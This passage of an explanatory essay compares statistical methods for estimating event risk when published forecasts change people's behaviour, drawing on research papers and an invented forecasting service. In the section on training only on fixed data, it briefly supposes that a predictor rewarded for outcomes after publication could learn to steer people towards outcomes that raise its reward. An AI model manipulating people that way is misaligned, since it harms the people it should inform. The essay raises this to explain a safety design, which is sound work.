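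Extreme weights also remain a problem. In *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior*, the doubly robust method still had a mean squared error of 128.3 on the long rankings. Self-normalising reduced the error to 6.6.

### Mixing a noisy estimate with a biased one

The biased estimate of 1.80% is wrong by 0.2 points, but the unbiased holdout estimate is typically wrong by 0.44. It would be odd to ignore the more accurate number because of its pedigree. The service can average the two, giving the holdout estimate a weight of λ and the exposed estimate 1 − λ. Let v_u be the variance of the unbiased estimate, v_b the variance of the biased one and b its bias. If their random errors are independent, which is nearly true here,

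mean squared error = λ²v_u + (1 − λ)²(v_b + b²)

Raising λ brings in more noise from the holdout set and removes bias and noise from the exposed cases. The two effects balance when λv_u = (1 − λ)(v_b + b²), so the best weight is

λ = (v_b + b²) / (v_u + v_b + b²)

With a bias b of 0.2 points, the best λ is 18% and the typical error is 0.19 points. A service that knew b exactly would subtract it, so the formula is for one that knows only roughly how large b is.

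It usually doesn't know even that. The natural estimate of b is the exposed estimate minus the holdout estimate, and its variance is v_u + v_b. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) points out that estimating the bias is therefore at least as hard as estimating the original quantity. So a holdout set too small to measure the risk is also too small to expose a moderate bias in any other estimate of it.

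For the invented service at ε = 1%, the estimated bias has a standard error of 0.45 points. A standard test would detect a true bias of 0.2 points in about 7% of years, compared with a false alarm in 5% of years if there were no bias. Reaching 80% power would take about 39 years, or four and a half years at ε = 10%. Pooling the data unless the difference is significant would therefore mean almost always pooling.

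Oberst and colleagues study a smoother rule, which puts the estimated bias directly into the formula for λ. The table shows typical errors in percentage points at ε = 1%. The last column uses the raw event rate among exposed people, 1.4%, as the biased estimate.

| | No bias | Bias of 0.2 points | Bias of 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld cases only | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Exposed cases only | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
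| Best mix, size of bias known | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mix with the bias estimated from the holdout set | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The automatic mix does better than the holdout set alone in all three columns, but it misses most of the possible gain because it often treats noise as bias.

Mixing the two estimates can also do harm. In a simulation where they were equally noisy, Oberst and colleagues found that mixing helped up to a bias of about two standard errors. Nearly all the methods they compared did worst at three to five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to do damage but still hard to detect. Much larger biases are harmless under most of these rules, because they are clear from the data and the rule then drops the biased estimate. For the invented service, whose exposed estimate is far more precise than its holdout estimate, mixing stops helping at a bias of roughly 1.5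 holdout standard errors, which is about 0.65 points at ε = 1% but only about 0.2 points at ε = 10%.

Oberst and colleagues also explain that, without outside information about the bias, no method can beat the unbiased estimate at every possible level of bias.

Outside information about the bias therefore helps a lot. Suppose clinicians are confident that unrecorded responses change the risk by no more than a tenth, so that b is at most 0.2 points. The service can then fix λ at 18% in advance, and its typical error will be between 0.10 and 0.19 points. If the clinicians are wrong and the bias is 0.6 points, the error will be 0.50 points, which is worse than using the holdout set alone. I think fixing λ this way is still better for most services, because other people can inspect and dispute a stated limit on the bias, whereas the automatic rule hides how little can be learned about the bias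 from the data.

### Correcting a large sample with a small one

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use a large, untrustworthy source without risking bias. The method takes a model's average prediction for a large population and subtracts the model's average error on a small sample with known outcomes. The invented service could train a model on exposed outcomes, average its forecasts over all 100,000 people and get 1.4%. On the withheld cases, these forecasts would be 0.6 points too low on average, apart from chance. Correcting for that error would give an estimate of 2.0% without any assumption about precautions.

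The trade-off for that safety is that the gain may be tiny. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of known outcomes required falls by about R² × 100%, where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. In the earlier two-group example, even a model that knew everyone's group and both groups' risks would explain under 5% of the variation, because luck mostly decides whether a rare event happens. With such a model, the service would need about 954 withheld cases instead of 1,000. The method is better suited to outcomes that a good model can predict almost exactly, such as the company profits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle experiment.

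*No Free Lunch* (2025) explains that poor predictions can make the estimate noisier than a plain average of the withheld outcomes. Multiplying the predictions by a tuning factor can prevent this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed factor, however biased the predictions are. But *No Free Lunch* adds that even with unlimited predictions, the tuned method relies heavily on the small sample.

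Exposed cases are more useful when the service wants a separate forecast for each person. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, fit a flexible model to a large sample with hidden biases, then use a small randomised sample to learn a simple correction. They were estimating treatment effects, but a service could use the same approach to learn the detailed pattern of risk from its 1,386 exposed events, and use the 20 withheld ones only to learn how that pattern changes without a forecast. Recalibrating an older model with two numbers, a and b, is a correction of this kind.

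Kallus and colleagues tested their method on 4,218 pupils from a Tennessee experiment that had randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. To create a biased sample, they removed the better-scoring half of the small-class pupils from most of the data. They kept a small randomised sample of rural and inner-city pupils. The two-step method predicted the effect of small classes more accurately than standard methods fitted to either sample alone.

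The guarantee depends on the bias having a simple form, such as a straight-line function of the recorded characteristics. That may not hold for forecasts, which change behaviour most where they are most alarming. In the two-group example, publishing forecasts lowers the high-risk group's rate from 11% to 5.9%, but the other group's only from 1% to 0.9%. Suppose the service exempts high-risk people from withholding and learns a single shift in log-odds from everyone else. This shift raises the high-risk group's 5.9% to about 6.5%, far short of 11%. Kallus and colleagues argue that extrapolating a correction is often safer than extrapolating the whole risk, but here the correction itself differs between the groups.

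Advertising and recommendation systems can make small random changes, an advantage most forecasters lack. In the Bing experiment, 95% of the random factors were between 0.52 and 1.74, and Bottou and colleagues found no significant effect on clicks or revenue per page. A forecasting service could make similarly small random changes to its risk figures and learn how people respond. But using those responses to estimate what happens with no forecast at all is extrapolation, and the service can observe that directly only by withholding forecasts.

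### When nobody knows how people will react

Weighting by actions assumes a good deal about how forecasts affect people. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) assume much less in *Performative Learning Theory*. They assume mainly that similar forecasts applied to similar populations lead to similar results, along with some technical conditions on the model and its loss function. They derive upper limits on how much worse a model can do in the wider population than on the sample it was trained on, when the sample, the population or both react to its forecasts.

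The limit depends on m/n, the share of the n people in the sample whose data change in response to forecasts. One part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as n grows. Another part grows with m/n and disappears in large samples only if m/n shrinks to zero. If 40% of exposed people change their behaviour, as in the invented service, collecting more exposed cases never removes this second part. Repeated refitting can increase it, and the increase may level off, continue steadily or become exponential with the number of refits, depending on how strongly people and models respond to each other.

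Rodemann and colleagues call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. An employment office that helps more of its clients find work learns less about how new clients would fare. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model's accuracy in the sample is misleading.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German labour-market records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed entry 14 days later. Treating these changes as reactions to forecasts, they calculate with 95% confidence that a refitted model's error in the population exceeds its error on the sample by at most 0.3. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of the 0.3 and reactions for 0.29. They present this only as an illustration, because a real application would need records of past forecasts,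 which are rarely available.

The 0.3 is in units of logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an event has a 2% risk, forecasting 2% for everybody gives an average loss of about 0.1. A guarantee of 0.3 would therefore be useless to the invented service, even if only 3% of people reacted.

In a second, partly simulated exercise with 41,585 people, the office sent between 1% and 50% of them to job training, starting with those at the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed. Rodemann and colleagues assumed that the training always worked. The guarantee became weaker as the office trained more people.

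These are upper limits for the worst case, so they don't prove that data from people who react are useless. The weighted estimate with a standard error of 0.064 points comes from a population in which 40% of people react, and it is accurate as long as its assumptions hold. The theory shows how much of that accuracy comes from the assumptions. Withholding forecasts at random provides cases with m/n close to zero without knowing how everybody else reacts.

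Rodemann and colleagues also advise forecasters to keep using the model fitted before anyone reacted, because it has the strongest guarantee, and to use later data to estimate how many people react. This advice holds only as long as the underlying risk doesn't drift.

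## Estimating the same risk without withholding anything

Weighting exposed cases by what people did still requires a small holdout set, because only people without a forecast show how often anyone takes precautions unprompted. A service that withholds nothing has to replace that information by varying the forecasts it publishes, studying people its alert rule already leaves out, reusing an old trial, or relying on assumptions. Some of these methods measure the effect of forecasts quite precisely, but they often compare one forecast with another, and estimating the no-forecast risk, f, requires a comparison with no forecast.

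### Adding noise to the published forecast

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, propose storing every published forecast and training a second model to predict the outcome from a person's characteristics and forecast together. The second model estimates

M(x, q) = 𝔼[Y | X = x, do(forecast = q)]

where "do" means that somebody sets the forecast to q, whatever the predictor would have said about a person with characteristics x. A service that knew M could work out the effects of a new predictor before deploying it. The method assumes that a forecast affects only the outcome of the person it concerns, and that it doesn't change people's recorded characteristics.

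A model that leaves out the published forecasts becomes less accurate as soon as the predictor changes. Suppose each extra point in the forecast moves the outcome by α points, and the mean squared difference between the new predictor's forecasts and the old one's is d². The model's mean squared error then rises by α²d².

Storing the forecasts is not enough to fix this. An ordinary predictor gives the same forecast to everyone with the same characteristics, so the records never show two such people with different forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such records cannot separate the effect of the forecast from that of the characteristics. In a simulation based on US census data, with 200,000 training cases, the second model attributed the whole effect to the forecast. When the predictor changed, it did worse than a model that ignored the forecasts.

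They identify three situations in which the effects can be separated. The simplest is random noise in the published forecasts, which some organisations already add to protect privacy. Similar people then see different forecasts by chance. If the noise has a limited range, the records show only what happens for forecasts within that range.

The effect of the forecast can also be separated from the effect of x when the forecast depends on x in a more complicated way than the outcome does. Suppose that, apart from any effect of the forecast, the outcome depends on x in a straight line, but the forecast also contains an x² term. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from people responding to the forecast, and its size shows how strongly they respond. This requires no randomness, but the analyst has to know that the true relationship is straight. If it is slightly curved, the analyst will mistake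 that curve for an effect of the forecast.

In the third situation, the forecast takes only a few values, such as "high" and "low". The forecast jumps at the boundary between two values while everything else changes smoothly, so a jump in outcomes there measures the forecast's effect. To apply the result away from the boundary, the analyst must also assume that the forecast has the same effect on everyone who gets it.

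In simulations that met any one of these conditions, the second model was as accurate as one trained under the new predictor, provided its inputs included the forecasts. With 200,000 cases, even a little noise was enough. With 5,000 cases, errors grew as the new predictor's forecasts moved further from the old ones, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a predictor in small steps.

Varying the published forecasts is not enough to show how people behave when they receive none. Suppose the invented service tells everyone that their risk is 2.0%, plus or minus noise. The share of people who take precautions rises linearly with the published figure, from 10% among people told 0% to 60% among people told 2%. Extending the line to a forecast of zero gives an event rate of 2.15%, above the true f of 2.0%, because a forecast of zero reassures some people who would have taken precautions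 if they had heard nothing. Here, withholding a forecast has the same effect as a forecast of 0.4%, but the service could find that out only by withholding some forecasts.

If the service somehow knew the 0.4%, adding noise would be efficient. Using noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points in 100,000 cases, it could estimate f with a standard error of about 0.12 points, compared with 0.44 from withholding 1% of forecasts for a year. However, the line would have to stay straight well outside the range of most published figures. Reducing the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 points would raise the standard error to about 0.6 points.

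Adding noise to forecasts also does some harm. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about 2,300 people a year would see a figure at least one point too low. Each would bear at least 0.37 points of added risk, more than half the excess harm of getting no forecast. Others would see figures that were too high and take more care, so the total number of events would stay the same in this example, but the 2,300 would still be worse off. The method is also not an option in some fields. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random.

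The coin-flip test of Gower-Winter and Krempl is an extreme version of the same approach, and it has the same blind spot.

### Comparing people on either side of an alert threshold

Many systems issue an alert only when a score passes a threshold. Patients just below the threshold are much like patients just above it, but they get no alert. A regression discontinuity design compares the two groups. Everyone who would get an alert under the rule still gets one, and unlike the noise method, the design uses data from people who got no alert.

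Those people's outcomes show f only if the absence of an alert has no effect. Doctors may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe, as they may when high-risk patients are exempt from withholding. If they do, the observed risk is higher than f.

The design also needs a lot of data. Suppose the invented service sends alerts only to people with a predicted risk above 5%, and an alert cuts the risk from 5% to 3%. Each year 1,000 people score just above the threshold and 1,000 just below. If the two groups were otherwise identical, the service would need about a year and a half of data to detect the difference with 80% power. But risk rises with the score even over a narrow range, so the service has to fit a line on each side and compare the two lines at the threshold. That doubles the standard error and increases the time needed to about six years. If the service instead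 flipped a coin to decide whether each of the same 2,000 people got an alert, the groups would be alike without fitted lines, and it would again need only a year and a half.

Hospitals rarely keep their models and thresholds fixed. When they adjust them using earlier patients' results, one patient's treatment can affect whether a later patient gets an alert, which the standard design doesn't allow for. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) handle this by calculating the score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold used so far. They then compare patients whose whole sets of scores are similar. The method requires that expected outcomes change smoothly with these scores and that the analyst can reconstruct the scores from the records.

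They tested the method in simulations of heart-disease prevention with 3,000 patients. In one, a clinic referred patients with a ten-year risk above 10%, then moved the threshold every 100 patients to keep referrals near 30%, and the threshold settled at around 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true effect was 24.7. The estimate was less precise when the model itself was changing and the outcome was a cardiovascular event. It was 13.2 points (interval 3.9 to 22.5), and the true effect was 9.0.

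A moving threshold can even help, because it widens the range of patients who can be compared. For example, a patient with a 12% risk gets a referral while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues warn against adjusting the threshold too early or too often, since it may then follow random noise. They also assume that nobody alters a patient's inputs to push the score over the threshold, but a worried doctor might well do that.

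Moving the threshold provides no evidence about patients who are always well above it. In the two-group example, the high-risk people with a no-forecast risk of 11% would always get an alert. The service would have to extrapolate to them from people near 5%, much as it would if it exempted them from withholding.

### Reusing an old trial

A trial in which some patients got no alerts, such as the kidney trial with its 2,971 hidden alerts, provides direct evidence about f. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) examines how far data from such a trial can be used to predict the results of a model that wasn't in it. The paper considers trials that assign whole hospitals, or other groups of users, to one of several models or to a control arm with no alerts.

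They assume that a patient's outcome depends on the patient's characteristics, on whether an alert appears, and on how well the model performs, because doctors pay less attention to a system that often raises false alarms. They also assume that an alert from a better model never leads to a worse outcome than the same alert from a worse one, and that when a model is silent, doctors act as if no model existed. The new model's results then follow from a search through the trial. For each kind of patient:

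- If the new model would stay silent, use the outcomes of similar patients who got no alert.
- If it would raise an alert, and an equally good model in the trial did so too, use the outcomes under that model.
- If only a worse model raised an alert, its outcomes are a lower limit on how well patients would do, and the best possible outcome is the upper limit.
- If only a better model raised an alert, its outcomes are the upper limit and the worst possible outcome is the lower one.
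- If no model in the trial raised an alert for such patients, anything from the worst to the best possible outcome could happen.

Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. The bounds can also be wide. Suppose 1% of all patients would get an alert from the new model but never got one in the trial. Their survival rate with an alert could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the bounds on overall survival are at least one percentage point apart. That is more than twice the difference in deaths reported for CONCERN, the successful hospital warning system.

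This is why they advise testing several models in one trial. Different models raise alerts for different patients, which leaves fewer patients with no relevant data. Including one model that is better than the eventual update and one that is worse also gives useful upper and lower limits. Testing several models also allows the assumptions to be checked. For example, if patients who got no alert fared differently in different arms, the absence of an alert must have affected their care. A hospital could use the same check before relying on a threshold design.

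Their simulation has four equally common kinds of patient and three arms: no alerts, a model that raises alerts for one kind of patient, and a model that raises them for two other kinds. One proposed update predicts the disease correctly in 62.5% of cases, but survival with it would be 48%. Another is correct in only 47.5% of cases, but survival would be 71%. The more accurate model raises alerts for obviously ill patients whom doctors are already watching, while the other raises them mainly for patients for whom an alert makes a big difference. Apart from sampling error, the trial bounds survival between 36% and 63% for the more accurate model and between 70% and 83% for the other, which is enough to choose between them.

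The control arm provides f without extrapolation, but only for the time of the trial. The method assumes that patients still respond to illness, alerts and treatment as they did then. If the underlying risk drifts, reusing the trial has the same weakness as never updating the forecast. The people in the control arm also went without alerts, so the method avoids only further withholding.

### Modelling the treatment instead

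If a hospital knew each patient's risk with and without aspirin, and how often doctors would prescribe it unprompted, it could calculate f from ordinary records. Weighting by recorded actions is a simple version of this calculation, and a causal model of treatment is a more ambitious one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that either would work well for most risk scores.

The problems with weighting by recorded actions also arise here. Where nearly every patient with certain readings gets aspirin, there are few outcomes without it to learn from, and where only some do, doctors' unrecorded reasons for giving it bias the comparison. Adding treatment as an input to the refitted score doesn't help, because the new score changes which kinds of patient doctors leave untreated. Assigning treatment at random would solve the problem, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider it worse than a holdout,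 in which doctors can still use their own judgement.

Without treatment records, there is much less to work with. Even an analyst who knows how the score's accuracy translates into prevented events has only the earlier formula for the excess harm:

average f − average g = k₁ − k₂ξ²

The analyst observes g, but f appears on both sides, because the score's mean squared error, ξ², measures its distance from f.

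A small example shows why this equation can't determine f. Suppose a population has two equal groups, the score gives both a risk of 2.0%, and 1.4% of each group suffer the event. Let k₁, the benefit of a perfect score, be 0.6 points, and let each squared point of error reduce that benefit by one point. f could be 2.0% in both groups, in which case the score is perfect and prevents 0.6 points. It could also be 2.2% in one group and 1.6% in the other, in which case the average is 1.9%, the score's mean squared error is 0.1, and the score prevents 0.5 points. Both pairs fit the records exactly, as do infinitely many others, and more data of the same kind would never rule any of them out.

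Digital platforms have richer records than most clinics. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have worked on estimating a platform's effect on its users from such records, without an experiment. Any such estimate for a forecasting service would still require either records from periods when the service issued no forecasts or an assumption about what happens when people see none.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also describe a stopgap that members of their group used for the Scottish score for emergency hospital admissions. They refitted the score to ordinary records and gave each person the higher of the old and refitted values. This prevents the worst failure, in which a warning works so well that the refitted score no longer gives it. In the pre-eclampsia example, the patients would keep the old score of 60% instead of the refitted 2%, so they would still get aspirin.

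But the higher value is not an estimate of f. If those patients' risk without a score fell to 40% or rose to 70%, the published figure would remain 60% as long as aspirin kept the observed rate low. Repeating the procedure worsens overestimates, because each update can raise a score but never lower it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider the procedure the best option they had at the time, but not a long-term solution.

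### Training only on fixed data

A service can also train on data that its forecasts never affected and ignore what happens after publication. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the Scientist AI, a much more general system that would estimate the probability of almost any statement about the world. Its predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of the predictor's published answers may not influence the training updates or the choice between candidate versions.

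Withholding answers is a safety measure. A predictor that developers reward for what happens after publication could learn to steer people towards outcomes that increase its reward. A counterfactual oracle avoids this because developers reward it only for answers that nobody reads. The Scientist AI gets no training signal from the effects of any published answer, so no answers have to be withheld.

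The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an action and require the predictor to predict what would happen if the system announced a given number. The system can also announce nothing, and its safety check compares the danger of answering with the danger of abstaining. So in principle someone could ask for f directly, as the probability of the event if the system announces nothing. The forecasts it publishes would normally be closer to g, because the proposed rule is that a released number should still be the predictor's estimate after people have seen it.

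The accuracy of the estimate of f depends on the data about silence. Clean records from before launch may far outnumber those any holdout could supply, but they become outdated. Suppose the invented service starts with a very large clean dataset and its no-forecast risk moves by 0.2 percentage points a year. The old data are off by 0.2 points after one year and 0.6 after three. Withholding 1% of forecasts gives a typical error of 0.37 points at that speed of drift, so the old data are more accurate for a little under two years. If the risk moved a tenth as fast, they would remain more accurate for nearly nine years.

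Bengio and colleagues assume that the causes of future events work the same way as those of past events, which still allows for drift. If patients get older and the predictor has learned how age affects risk, it can adjust without new outcomes. It can't adjust to a new treatment or virus that has no close precedent in its data. In Fybish and Susnjak's terms, training on fixed data keeps out changes that the model itself causes but misses many that come from outside.

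The design allows a later training run to use a larger dataset that includes outcomes seen after publication as ordinary observations. If the records include what the system announced, a good predictor should not mistake g for f. However, it could not tell whether the risk is 2.0% in both groups or 2.2% in one and 1.6% in the other, so it could honestly report only that it is uncertain. Cases where the safety check blocked an answer would add little, because the check selects unusual cases. A few cases with answers withheld at random would be much more informative, and they could enter the next dataset like any other observation.

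This proposal is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for preparing the dataset but do not give a finished procedure, and they leave errors from limited data and computing power mostly to future work. No one has measured the method's accuracy, so it cannot yet be compared with that of a holdout.

### The methods compared

| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | People left unwarned | Typical failure |
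|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to forecasts | Stored forecasts and outcomes for many people | The response to published numbers extends to silence | None, but some see figures that are too low | Measures the effect of different forecasts and misjudges silence |
| Comparing cases at an alert threshold | Scores and outcomes for many people near the threshold | Nobody manipulates scores, and silence doesn't reassure | Only those the alert rule already leaves out | Gives no evidence about people far above the threshold |
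| Reusing an old trial | A trial with a no-alert arm and preferably several models | Patients and doctors respond as they did in the trial | The control arm, once | Bounds are too wide or out of date |
| Modelling treatment | Full records of treatment and the reasons for it | No unrecorded reason for treating affects the outcome | None | Treated and untreated patients differ in ways nobody recorded |
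| Using ordinary records without treatment data | Stored forecasts and outcomes | The analyst knows the form of the true relationship | None | Many different values of f fit equally well |
| Taking the higher of the old and refitted scores | The old score and ordinary records | Overestimating risk does little harm | None | Scores rise over time and can't follow a falling risk |
| Training on fixed data | A large dataset from before deployment | Past causes still explain present risk | None | Misses changes that have no precedent in the data |
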